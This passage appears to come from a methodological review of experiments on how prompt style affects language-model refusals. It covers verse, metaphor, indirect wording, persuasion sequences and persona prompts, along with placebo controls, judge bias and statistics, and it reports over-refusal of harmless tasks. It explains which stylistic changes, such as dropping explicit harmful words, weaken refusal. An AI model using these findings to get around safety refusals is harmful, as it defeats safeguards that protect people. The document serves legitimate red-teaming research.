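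If the experimenter keeps only the 90 refused requests and sends them again unchanged, about five will now get harmful answers. None can flip the other way, since all 90 started as refusals, so the split is five to zero, as in the McNemar example, even though the style hasn't changed. If the experimenter keeps only the 10 answered requests instead, about five would turn into refusals, which would look like the effect of removing a component responsible for half of the unsafe answers. Across all 100 requests, the two groups of flips would cancel.

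McNemar's test does not correct for this selection, which makes flips in one direction more likely than in the other even when the feature has no effect. Sorokoletova and colleagues selected in both ways in their 30-pair poetry ablation, removing devices from poems that had received unsafe answers and adding them to prose that had received safe ones. Some of the flips they counted may therefore have been random, although they turned off the model's random word choice for at least part of their study, which should limit the problem.

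To learn how often a style overturns an existing refusal, an experimenter still has to start with prompts the model refused, as Chowdhury and colleagues do in a separate analysis. Using one run to select those prompts and a fresh run as the baseline allows flips in both directions again. Rerunning the selected prompts or giving them a placebo rewrite would also show how many flips to expect without the feature.

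### Sampling combinations instead of testing them all

When a full factorial is too large, experimenters can test a random sample of combinations and estimate each factor's effect statistically. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) did this for over-refusal. The study gave 16 open-weight models three harmless tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. Each prompt asked how one of 15 personas, which varied in gender, race, religion or disability, would label a text. The prompts used nine phrasings, which combined three ways of asking with three answer formats, from open to strictly limited. Each text therefore had 135 possible versions, and the study sampled 10 of them.

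They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of refusal by adding separate terms for the model, task, persona and phrasing. The coefficient for a Black persona was 2.62, meaning the odds of refusal were about 14 times those for the reference persona. The coefficient was 2.18 for a White persona and 0.06 for a man. The task of rating offensiveness had a coefficient of 4.16 relative to the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The most extreme coefficients, −19.34 for two Qwen2.5 models, shouldn't be taken literally. The larger model never refused, so almost any large negative coefficient would fit it equally well.

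They also ran a sensitivity analysis, which ranks factors by how much the outcome depends on them. For a yes-or-no outcome, a factor's score before rescaling is the average distance between the refusal rate at each of its levels and the overall refusal rate. The choice of model mattered most, followed by task, persona and phrasing. The ranking depends on which levels the experimenters include. For example, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts and Qwen2.5-32B refused none, so including both makes the choice of model look very important.

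Neither method detects interactions when used this way. In the invented example, overall compliance is 20.5%. It is 27% with a metaphor and 14% without, each 6.5 points from the overall rate. For vocabulary, the distance is 11.5 points. The index would rank vocabulary above metaphor but would not show that most of their effect comes from the combination.

The persona study seems to contain such a case. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17.3% of the offensiveness prompts that had a persona and none that didn't. With a persona and an open answer format, it refused 52%. Open formats made up about a third of the prompts, so they account for nearly all of its refusals. This model apparently refused only when a prompt had both a persona and an open format, even though phrasing came last in the overall ranking. Regressions can include interaction terms, but the experimenter must add them and have enough data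 to estimate them.

### Matching conversations in chat logs

When researchers can't run an experiment, for example because a provider has withdrawn the model, they may still have records of its conversations. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used such records to measure whether users leave a conversation after a refusal. Because models choose words partly at random, they sometimes refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. In one case, the same prompt appeared word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and answered once. Among such prompts, chance largely determines which users get a refusal.

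The study covered 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some models appeared in more than one pool, making 19 combinations of model and pool. Kireyev matched opening messages on their content and an automated risk score. The main estimates used a statistical model to adjust for content and risk score across all the risky prompts, including those without a close match.

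Thirteen combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment changed the estimates substantially for some models. For Koala-13b, it shrank the raw gap from 21 points to 3, because the prompts the model refused tended to come from users who were less likely to continue anyway.

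Matching can't account for differences that the researcher hasn't measured, and Kireyev names stylistic features as one possibility. A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. In six of the 13 combinations, the factor would have to change the odds of refusal more than threefold between matched prompts.

Kireyev's study measures how refusal affects users, and its method would be harder to apply to how style affects refusal. Whether a model refuses a prompt depends partly on randomness in the model's choice of words, but users choose how to word their prompts, and they may change the wording because of an earlier refusal. In one pool of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal retried or escalated the request. Restyled prompts may therefore come disproportionately from users whose plain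 requests the model had already refused, which would make the style look less effective than it is. Correcting for this would require matching prompts on what they request while letting the style vary, but the numerical representations of text used for matching capture both the request and its style.

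## What besides style can change within a matched pair?

Placebo rewrites and reruns measure how much responses change through rewording and chance, but they can't show whether both prompts in a matched pair still contain the same request. A poem may leave out part of the request in its prose original, or be three times as long. It may also lead the model to reply in verse, which a judge may read less accurately than prose. An experimenter who overlooks any of these changes could mistake its effect for that of rhyme or metaphor.

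### When the rewrite changes the request

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) shows how strongly semantic drift can affect refusal. It tested a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for less. In the smaller requests, Jordan asked nine commercial models for an opinion, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of these when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger version. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

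The technique brought no significant gain on public benchmark requests that models had refused. Most of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or a script, while the opinion questions called only for a judgment. To test whether this difference mattered, Jordan selected benchmark requests that a model had refused in some of four tries and answered in others. For 265 of them, a language model wrote a version requesting an explanation of the same topic, and Jordan sent each version to the target model four times. In 263 cases, the target model never refused.

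Some of the original requests would also have gone four tries without a refusal, by luck. To estimate how many, Jordan treated each request's refusal rate *p* as unknown and updated a flat prior on the earlier tries. If a model refused *r* times in *n* tries, the chance of no refusals in four more is

*P* = E[(1 − *p*)⁴], where *p* ~ Beta(1 + *r*, 1 + *n* − *r*)

With *n* = 4, this gives 28% after one refusal, 12% after two and 4% after three. Over all 265 requests, the expected number is about 29. A more cautious calculation, based on trying each original again, gives at most 82.

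Jordan's rewriting changed the goal *G*. A harmless example of the same change is replacing "Give me a recipe for a loaf of white bread" with "Explain why bread dough rises". Both requests are about bread, but an answer to the second wouldn't tell anyone how to bake a loaf. If a model refuses the first request and answers the second, it hasn't become more willing to supply recipes.

Jordan had not yet run a paraphrase control that kept the deliverable the same, so rewording alone could explain part of the result, though probably only a little. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms, and paraphrasing changed no model's refusal rate by more than 2.4 percentage points. But Jordan used borderline requests, and the models' responses to those may be easier to change.

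Several other stylistic changes, including the past tense and fictional scenarios, can also alter what is being requested. If a model refuses all 100 plain requests, but 10 of the styled versions have become requests for explanations, its refusal rate could fall by 10 percentage points even if style has no effect.

Making a message indirect seems especially likely to change its meaning. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether wording affects how AI agents treat each other in the party game Werewolf. A model rewrote the agents' messages using different politeness strategies, and two researchers checked whether the meaning had survived. Both judged that it had in 12 of 13 messages softened with hedges or deference, but in only 1 of 13 that made the point indirectly. Overall, they agreed on meaning only slightly more often than chance would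 predict (Cohen's κ = 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement), because one of them flagged far more losses.

Asking whether a rewrite means the same thing as the original is evidently too loose a check. A stricter one would be to show someone only the rewrite, have them list what a complete answer must contain, and compare that list with one made for the original. For a recipe, the list would include ingredients, quantities and steps. In a pilot, Li and colleagues automated a similar check by requiring a model to recover each message's structured content from the rewrite alone.

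Experimenters should also report results without the rewrites that may have changed a request's intent. Zhou and colleagues had a judge compare each reworded request with its original. They then recalculated the share of requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one form, using only the rewrites that kept the intent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, so changes in intent explained little of their result.

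### Who should check the pairs?

Language models can check hundreds of pairs faster than people can, but they may miss more of the bad ones. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on grammar benchmarks, where each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. In the English set, about 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs, and for 19 pairs, at most half of the judges agreed with the intended label. When three models chose the better sentence in each pair, they caught between 9% and 20% of these bad pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%.

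The models still agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95% of all pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. Bad pairs are so rare that a validator that approved every pair would agree with people about 95% of the time and catch none of the bad ones, so a high agreement rate is poor evidence that a set of pairs is clean. The detection rates are rough because there were only 19 bad pairs. The gap between models and people was smaller in Quebec French, where the models caught 38 to 46% of bad pairs and one person caught 50%.

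Deleting pairs that the validators wrongly flagged also raised the scores of the models under test. Among pairs that people accepted, ten open-weight models scored 18.9 points lower on those that the main validator flagged than on those it passed. Tang and Qu found the same bias in Dutch, with a gap of 13.4 points.

A similar bias could arise in tests of refusal. If a validator can't interpret an obscure metaphor, it may mark the poem as having lost the goal of the original prompt, and the experimenter will drop the pair. The models under test might not have been able to interpret the poem either. The remaining poems would be the easiest for models to interpret, which would make verse look more effective than it is.

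People should therefore check a random sample of pairs, including ones the validator passed. Experimenters can also plant deliberately broken pairs and count how many the validator catches. Li and colleagues tested their automatic checks on 315 constructed rewrites, some sound and some broken, and the checks classified at least 97.8% of each kind correctly. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this test supplements human review but doesn't replace it.

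A second check is whether the intended feature changed at all. In the same study, Li and colleagues varied the range of vocabulary and sentence structures a speaker used. Two researchers compared 62 pairs of passages without knowing which version was which, and both identified the intended relation in 82% of them. After a third annotator settled the 11 disagreements, the consensus matched the intended relation in 57 pairs (92%). All five misses involved subtle contrasts, either between restricted and neutral language or between the original and a neutral paraphrase.

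Two language models made the same comparisons and ranked the three levels correctly every time. But Qwen3.5-27B rated the neutral paraphrase as no different from the original in 97% of pairs, while GPT Luna 5.6 did so in 63%. One model may therefore rate a placebo rewrite as neutral when another does not.

Measurements of the text showed that the "high range" passages used rarer and more varied words than the neutral ones but didn't measurably differ in sentence structure, a distinction the listeners could not reveal. In practice, that condition therefore tested vocabulary.

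### Why test the style on harmless requests too?

A style that reduces refusals of harmful requests might weaken refusal of harm in particular, make the model less likely to refuse anything, or make all its answers worse. Researchers can separate these possibilities by also testing the style on harmless requests, if those closely match the harmful ones.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built a matched set to compare refusals made because the model doesn't know the answer with refusals made because answering would be unsafe. Existing datasets for the two differ in topic and format, so comparing them directly would mix those differences with the reason for refusal. The 213 quadruples in the new set hold topic and format nearly constant.

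For example, two versions of a question about how to find a phone number can be refused for different reasons. The knowledge version names a person who doesn't exist, and the safety version seeks a real person's private number. Each has a control, made with a small edit that makes the question answerable, such as naming a public office. Comparing each refused question with its control removes most of the effect of topic and format, leaving the effect of the reason for refusing.

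Son and colleagues started with 269 quadruples that had passed automatic checks and kept the 213 for which all six of their models refused both refusal questions and answered both controls. The resulting set suits a study of what happens inside a model during refusal, but it can't be used to estimate how often models refuse, because the filter selected quadruples by outcome.

For style, the equivalent quadruple is a harmful and a harmless request, each in a plain and a styled version. If a style lowered refusals by 20 points on harmful requests and by 15 points on harmless ones that the model tends to refuse, only 5 points of the drop would be specific to harm.

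Rewording can also make models refuse harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Depending on the model, 6 to 18% of the originally answered prompts, or a similar share of the whole set, were refused in at least one new form. For 5 to 13% of harmful requests, responses went from safe to unsafe. Rewording seems to cause both new refusals and new unsafe responses, although the harmless prompts weren't matched item by item with the harmful ones.

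Matching item by item introduces its own errors. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful request in their role-play study, and later found that one counterpart was still harmful and another was malformed. Removing both pairs changed the results they rechecked by at most 0.81 percentage points, but no one outside the study had validated the remaining pairs.

They also placed their harmless requests inside one fictional role-play scenario with closing instructions. The judge labeled 31.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses as harmful compliance and only 14.3% as useful, safe help. The surrounding text apparently introduced harmful content of its own. When a harmful request in the same setting gets a harmful answer, some of the harm may therefore come from that text, and an experiment with only harmful requests would not reveal this.

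### How would one control for length?

Sorokoletova and colleagues' poems were 3.3 times as long as the prose. They allowed for this in their analysis of the model's attention by averaging over groups of words, but that can't remove any effect of length on whether the model refuses.

A length-matched design would cross length with verse, as in this harmless example.

| | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
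| About 10 words | "Give me a recipe for a loaf of white bread." | "Give me a recipe, plainly said, / for a loaf of white bread." |
| About 30 words | "We have a small kitchen with one oven and a table. We bake there on weekdays whenever we have time. Give me a recipe for a loaf of white bread." | "We have a small kitchen, one oven, a table, / and bake there on weekdays whenever we're able. / Give me a recipe, plainly said, / for a loaf of white bread." |

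If a long prose version of a request weakens refusal as much as a long poem does, and a short couplet has no effect, the cause is the padding, not the verse. The padding has to say the same thing in both long versions, because even a dull remark about a kitchen suggests an innocent purpose. Padding placed after the request separates it from the model's reply, so experimenters could put the padding first in half the pairs and last in the other half. They should also match length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, because a rare word may take up several.

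### A response can be neither a refusal nor harmful

Even with well-matched prompts, the result depends on what the experimenter counts. This choice made a large difference to the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the five-form study by Zhou and colleagues.

| Form of the request | Refusal (%) | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 71.4 | 14.9 |
| Paraphrase | 71.6 | 14.3 |
| Indirect question | 61.6 | 7.3 |
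| English mixed with Chinese | 63.2 | 6.5 |
| Chinese | 58.6 | 7.8 |

Indirect questions lowered refusals by about 10 points but also halved harmful compliance. An experimenter who counted only refusals would conclude that indirect wording had made the model more dangerous. Assuming no response counted as both a refusal and harmful, the share that was neither rose from about 14% to 31%. Some of those responses may have been unfinished, because the study limited each one to 256 tokens. A limit like this could cut off harmful content in styles that encourage long introductions, such as fiction.

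For this reason, Chowdhury and colleagues added a third label, "other", to cover safe discussion, irrelevant or empty answers, and fragments with too little substance. They counted concrete help as harmful compliance, even if it was partial or followed a disclaimer.

Simple scoring methods merge "other" with harmful compliance. A keyword judge, for example, looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success, however vague or useless. Such judges are also easy to fool. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 287 refusals that a keyword judge had scored correctly and added a sentence announcing an answer to the start of each. The judge then marked all 287 as unsafe.

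A detailed answer can still be wrong. *StrongREJECT*, a 2024 benchmark, addressed jailbreaks that get an answer of little use, and *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured the loss on questions with known answers, including school mathematics. The model first received instructions to refuse these questions, and jailbreaks then got it to answer them. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

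Tax = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀

Here *A*₀ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and *A*₁ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. If accuracy falls from 90% to 63%, the tax is 30%.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that this loss shrinks as models become more capable. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost very little under nearly all of them. The test used harmless biology questions, so applying the result to harmful ones assumes they would suffer a similar loss. Answer quality remains a serious concern for stylistic ablations on small open-weight models. Experimenters can measure it safely by rewriting harmless questions with known answers in the same style.

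### Judges can respond to style as well

A model may answer a poem in verse or a scene in character, so the style of the response can change with the style of the request. If the judge misclassifies such responses more often, its errors will look like an effect of style on refusal.

Zhou and colleagues isolated this kind of error by adding fixed passages before or after 600 replies without changing the replies themselves. A brief refusal placed before harmful content changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A claim of educational purpose changed 12.3% of the verdicts of Llama Guard 4, a model built to detect unsafe content. The verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another such model, changed no more often than they did between identical runs.

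Passages that altered only the tone had a much smaller effect, changing about 2% of the two vulnerable judges' verdicts. This figure is more relevant to most stylistic components. Human reviewers checked 100 changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as judge errors. In the other ten, the original benchmark had labeled replies as refusals although they contained usable harmful content. Most of these replies were in the style of role-play, which may be harder to score.

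Taking the majority of three verdicts lowered GPT-4o-mini's figure only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Changing the scoring instruction to a short rubric in the style of StrongREJECT, with instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content, lowered it to 1.7%.

Formatting can bias judges too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five general-purpose models strongly preferred responses with markdown formatting to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73 to 97% of the time, while people chose it 57% of the time. However, the judges were choosing the better response, not deciding whether a response was safe.

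A little algebra shows how such errors distort an ablation. If the true rate of harmful compliance is *t*, and the judge marks a share *s* of harmful responses and a share *f* of all others as unsafe, the observed rate is

*o* = *s* · *t* + *f* · (1 − *t*)

Suppose the true rate of harmful responses, *t*, is 20% for both prose and verse, and the judge's false positive rate, *f*, is 2%. If the judge catches 95% of harmful responses in prose but only 75% in verse, the observed rates are 20.6% and 16.6%. Verse then appears to make the model safer, although it changed only the judge's accuracy. If the judge instead caught 95% of harmful responses in verse but marked 10% of harmless ones as unsafe, the observed rate for verse would be 27%.

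Once *s* and *f* are known for each style, the experimenter can calculate the true rate as *t* = (*o* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). To estimate them, people need to label a random sample of responses in every style, because a single accuracy figure for the whole dataset would hide differences between styles. Zhou and colleagues checked their judge by language and found that its agreement with a human on harmful compliance was κ = 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text. Each group had only 55 to 75 responses, too few to rule out a modest difference in accuracy.

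### How much could the uncertain labels matter?

When judges disagree or fail to return a label, the experimenter can calculate how far those cases could shift the result. Suppose that out of *N* pairs, *a* styled responses are clearly harmful and *u* are uncertain, while *b* plain responses are clearly harmful and *v* are uncertain. The effect of the style must then lie between

(*a* − *b* − *v*)/*N* and (*a* + *u* − *b*)/*N*

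The lower bound counts every uncertain plain response as harmful and every uncertain styled response as harmless, and the upper bound does the opposite. Suppose that in 100 pairs, 40 styled responses are harmful and 10 are uncertain, while 15 plain responses are harmful and 5 are uncertain. The effect is then between 20 and 35 percentage points. These bounds cover only uncertainty about the labels, not the additional uncertainty from sampling just 100 requests.

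Jordan calculated bounds of this kind for the door-in-the-face experiment, in which two models from other companies judged every reply. For Claude Opus 5, the gain stayed between 33.5 and 39.3 points however the disputed replies were counted. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judges disagreed on 20 to 29% of replies, depending on the condition, and the effect could be from −27.2 to +18.0 points. Chowdhury and colleagues reassigned their "other" labels similarly.

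Bounds like these assume that the undisputed labels are correct, but two judges can make the same mistake. In the door-in-the-face study, one author labeled 100 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts. The two judges agreed on 89 of these replies, and the author's label matched theirs on 81. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labeled the reply as declining and the author labeled it as compliance. The 100 replies were chosen to be difficult, so the judges' error rate is probably lower overall. But if the judges miss compliance more often in one style than in another, the true effect could lie outside the bounds.

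## Do rhyme, meter and metaphor matter separately?

Researchers at Icaro Lab added and removed poetic devices one at a time and found that no single device explained why verse weakens refusal. Adding or removing one device, such as rhyme, changed the safety label of about one response in six. Among the vocabulary edits, only moving explicit harmful words between a poem and its prose version had a consistent effect, which suggests that poems weaken refusal partly by leaving such words out. But the experiment used only 30 pairs of prompts and one model, and it had no placebo rewrite.

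The lab's original study, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), did not settle whether rhyme, meter and metaphor matter separately. Sorokoletova and colleagues investigated this in May 2026 using Qwen3-14B.

### Lotman's levels, tried on a couplet

Their list of devices follows the linguistic, formal and semantic levels that Lotman distinguished in the 1960s and 1970s. The table removes seven devices, one at a time, from a harmless couplet:

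"O baker, tell me, ere the night has fled, / the way to raise a pale and pillowed bread."

| Level | Device removed | The changed part | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Alliteration | "a white and pillowed bread" | The color is slightly different |
| Linguistic | Archaic words | "Baker, tell me before the night has fled" | The line has lost its regular rhythm |
| Linguistic | Interrupted syntax | "O baker, tell me the way to raise a pale and pillowed bread / ere the night has fled" | The meter is gone |
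| Formal | Rhyme | "ere the night has gone" | The night no longer flees, so a small metaphor is gone |
| Formal | Meter | "ere the whole of the night has fled, / the way to raise pillowed bread" | "Pale" is gone, and the alliteration with it |
| Formal | Line break | Both lines run together | No words changed |
| Semantic | Metaphor | "a pale and tender bread" | The alliteration is gone |

Only the line break can be removed on its own. This fits Lotman's view that rhyme leads readers to compare the meanings of the words it joins. Queiroz likewise describes verse as a system of interacting constraints, and singles out enjambment, where a sentence runs past the end of a line. Enjambment depends on both syntax and line, two of Lotman's levels, so an experimenter can't remove it without rewriting the sentence or moving the break.

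For their later analysis of the model's attention, Sorokoletova and colleagues merged figurative language, archaic words and metaphorical vocabulary into one category.

### Thirty pairs, edited in both directions

Sorokoletova and colleagues removed each device from poems that had received unsafe answers and added it to prose that had received safe ones. On average, adding or removing a device changed about 16% of the safety labels. Removing rhyme changed 5 of 30 labels, and adding it changed 7 of 30.

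With so few pairs, the true rates could be quite different. For a proportion *p* observed in *n* cases, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

This gives intervals of about 7–34% for removing rhyme and 12–41% for adding it. Rhyme therefore probably doesn't change the outcome in most pairs like these, but it could change it in a third of them or hardly any. The intervals are also too wide to rank rhyme against the average device.

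Editing in both directions helps because the possible explanations predict different results:

- If one device were decisive, removing it would make nearly every poem's answer safe, and adding it would make nearly every prose answer unsafe.
- If a poem needed all its devices, removing any of them would make the answer safe, but adding only one to prose would do nothing.
- If any device were enough, adding one would work, but removing one would not.

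Rhyme changed a minority of labels, in both directions, which fits none of these. Each device may contribute a little until the total passes some threshold. Or the cause may lie outside the devices, and an edit changes the label only when it happens to disturb that cause.

Seven prose requests became unsafe with rhyme. Sorokoletova and colleagues attributed those changes to the words that the rhyme had displaced. If they are right, an unrhymed rewording that dropped the same words might have worked as well.

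Experimenters can avoid this problem by placing the important words inside the line. For example, "Give me a recipe, and keep it plain, / for a loaf of white bread with the taste of grain" rhymes, but the same couplet ending in "the taste of wheat" does not. Both versions ask for a white bread recipe and have the same rhythm and line breaks. With several hundred such pairs, experimenters could measure the effect of rhyme almost in isolation.

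The vocabulary tests gave the clearest result. Moving explicit harmful terms between the prose and verse versions consistently changed the safety of responses, but the other vocabulary edit had no consistent effect.

There is less evidence on figurative language. In examples that Sorokoletova and colleagues built on a single prompt, the answer stayed unsafe whether they reduced the figurative language or added a whole paragraph of it. The added paragraph is weak evidence because the answer was already unsafe, and a label with only two values can't show whether it became more so. Removing technical terms from the same prompt seemed to change how the model interpreted the request, but the answer was still unsafe.

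The researchers still think figurative language contributes in combination with other devices, because some versions of a prompt with several devices had a different level of risk from versions without those devices. Each of these trajectories follows one prompt through a series of edits, so they illustrate what can happen but can't show how often it does.

### Would a neutral rewording have changed as many labels?

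Whether 16% is a lot depends on how many labels would change if someone reworded the prompts without changing the devices. Sorokoletova and colleagues report no such control in the main text or the appendix, so the comparison has to come from other experiments.

The five-form study by Zhou and colleagues is the nearest substitute. For each combination of model and rewording, they counted how many of the 370 requests changed label in either direction. The median was 26 (7%) and the range was 6 to 64 (2 to 17%). Randomness hardly mattered, since no safety label changed when they sent the original wording to two of the models five times at temperature 0.

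The 7% and 16% figures aren't directly comparable because they describe different kinds of prompts. Most requests in the five-form study got safe answers in every form. In each of the 30 poetry pairs, the prose version got a safe answer and the verse version got an unsafe one. Those prompts were already sensitive to wording, so a placebo would probably have changed more of their labels.

To compare the figures roughly, suppose a single device affects only requests that a whole poem would also affect. Turning requests into verse made at least 41% of the safe prose answers unsafe on the full benchmark, so a rate of 16% among the selected pairs would correspond to about 0.16 × 0.41 = 7% of all prose requests that got safe answers. This matches the median for rewordings, but that median isn't a pure placebo rate because it counts changes in both directions and includes translations into Chinese.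 A typical device might do somewhat more than a neutral rewording, or no more at all.

Removing rhyme looks even less distinctive when compared with paraphrasing, which targeted no particular device. In the five-form study, DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers to about 70 of the original requests but only 51 of the paraphrases, so at least 19 of the 70 (27%) became safe, compared with 17% when the lab removed rhyme. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the minimum was 7 of 56, and for the other three models it was 4% or less. Some of these changes may be due to semantic drift, since the judge found that 8% of the paraphrases had lost the original intent.

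Even an edit with no average effect can change many individual results. Jordan rewrote 100 requests, changing only who was said to benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the altruistic versions and 76.5% of the self-serving ones, a difference well within chance. Of the 88 pairs with ratings for both versions, 32 had different refusal rates. The altruistic version was refused more often in 15 of those pairs and less often in 17. Each version ran only four times, so some of these differences are noise. An experimenter who had selected pairs by outcome, and so could see changes in only one direction, might have mistaken them for an effect.

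In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of control that the poetry experiment lacked, though they altered a small model's activations rather than its prompts. Amplifying a feature associated with commands made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered, while amplifying randomly chosen features caused refusal in 18% of cases. Without the random features, a reader might have mistaken an 18% effect for evidence that a particular feature mattered.

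The rhyme result depends heavily on the missing placebo rate, meaning how often neutral rewordings would make the selected prose answers unsafe. Seven or more changes in 30 would happen by chance in only about one in 250 experiments if that rate were 7%, but in about one in seven if it were 15%.

A larger experiment could settle this. It would need about 157 prompts, five times as many as the lab used, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a device that changes 16% of labels and a placebo that changes 7%. This estimate uses Kotawala's formula and assumes that the two edits produce different labels for 17% of prompts.

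### Accumulated irregularities or missing trigger words?

Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that successful poems both deviate enough from ordinary text and replace explicit harmful words with softer, often metaphorical ones. A simpler explanation is that the poems succeed mostly because they leave out the explicit words, and that rhyme, meter and metaphor matter mainly because they displace those words.

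The lab's results fit the simpler explanation at least as well. The edit that targeted explicit words had a consistent effect, while edits to single devices usually had none. When adding rhyme did change the results, the lab traced the change to displaced words. These findings can be explained without a separate effect of irregularity, but they don't rule one out, because the poems that received unsafe answers had both properties.

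Evidence from outside poetry shows that text doesn't have to be irregular to weaken refusal. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of 647 harmful requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. The main results also held for Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family as the one in the poetry experiment. Indirect phrasing changes more than individual words, so these results are better evidence that explicitness matters than that trigger words in particular do.

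Rhyme and meter aren't necessary either, since the five prose styles that Galisai and colleagues tested also weakened refusal. The style based on stream of consciousness was the least effective, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 36.8%, and the one that used archaic theological language was the most effective. If irregularity were the main cause, stream of consciousness should have done better because its syntax is broken. Its low ASR is also weak evidence against Queiroz's conjecture that experimental prose would weaken refusal more than verse, which averaged 43% on an earlier set of models. But the interpretive tasks that came with the styles may explain the ranking.

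There is also some reason to doubt that metaphor itself strongly affects models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on inference and question answering, using both metaphorical text and literal paraphrases. Word overlap and sentence length affected performance more than metaphorical content did. These were comprehension tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal, but they make it plausible that a metaphor in a harmful request affects refusal more by replacing particular words than by being a metaphor.

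The strongest evidence against a purely lexical explanation comes from syntax, which belongs to Lotman's linguistic level. Klerings and colleagues rewrote harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms without changing their meaning, and found that at least one form substantially raised the ASR for each of 16 models. A language model did the rewriting, so some words probably changed as well, but the task didn't require removing the main harmful terms. Form can evidently weaken refusal while those terms remain. It is unknown whether rhyme and meter have a similar effect.

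### Which combinations would decide between them?

Testing the two versions missing from the original comparison, verse with explicit words and prose with softened ones, would help to decide between the competing explanations, which predict different results for Qwen3-14B. That model's ASR was about 10% for prose with explicit words and 47% for verse with softened ones.

| Explanation | Predicted ASR, prose with softened words | Predicted ASR, verse with explicit words |
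|---|---|---|
| Missing trigger words | About 47% | About 10% |
| Poetic form | About 10% | About 47% |
| Only the two together | About 10% | About 10% |
| Separate contributions that add up | Between 10% and 47% | About 57% minus the rate for softened prose |

Sorokoletova and colleagues came close to filling in this table on a small scale by moving explicit terms between versions. If the effect was equally strong in both directions, missing trigger words would be the best explanation. But putting a metaphor in a plain instruction also makes the instruction odd. For example, "Give me a recipe for a pale pillow" has softer vocabulary but doesn't read like ordinary prose.

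An experimenter could use vague words instead of metaphors, as in "Give me a recipe for a baked food". That sentence is perfectly regular, but vague words tend to lose the goal, and the user might now get a recipe for a cake. Metaphors tend to keep the goal but add irregularity, so it would help to run both versions. If each had an ASR near 47%, and the vague version still got the specific harmful help that the original requested, irregularity would explain little of the effect.

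Testing whether irregularities accumulate requires more than these four versions, because the number of devices has to vary while the important words stay fixed. Five devices can be combined in 2⁵ = 32 ways, or 64 with both explicit and softened words. Instead of running every combination, the experimenter could randomly choose which devices each request receives. If the lab's 1,200 requests were divided evenly by number of devices (zero to five) and vocabulary (explicit or softened), each group would have 100 requests, enough to detect a rise close to the size of the verse effect.

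If the attack success rate rose with the number of devices only when the words were softened, the lab's combined explanation would be right. If it rose equally with explicit words, the devices would have an effect of their own. If it didn't rise at all, the wording would explain the attack's success. Each added device also tends to lengthen the prompt, so the versions with fewer devices would need neutral padding to match the length.

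### One model, with thinking mode off

Sorokoletova and colleagues turned off Qwen3-14B's ability to write out its reasoning before it answers. This may matter a great deal for poems, because a model that first restates a poem in plain words puts the missing trigger words back into the text it is processing, and might then refuse. If so, replacing explicit words would be less effective at preventing refusal, and the relative importance of the devices could change too. The researchers note that others could repeat the method on models trained to reason.

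They also argue that the mechanism is probably shared across models, because poems weaken refusal in so many of them. But two models can fail on the same poem for different reasons, one because the poem lacks explicit words and another because its syntax is unusual. Results for verse in the original study also varied widely between models, which shows that the devices don't affect all models equally.

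Published replications on other models of the experiment that tested each device separately are hard to find. The studies of syntax and explicitness cover more models but don't isolate rhyme or meter.

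## Do word choice, tense and tone matter without verse?

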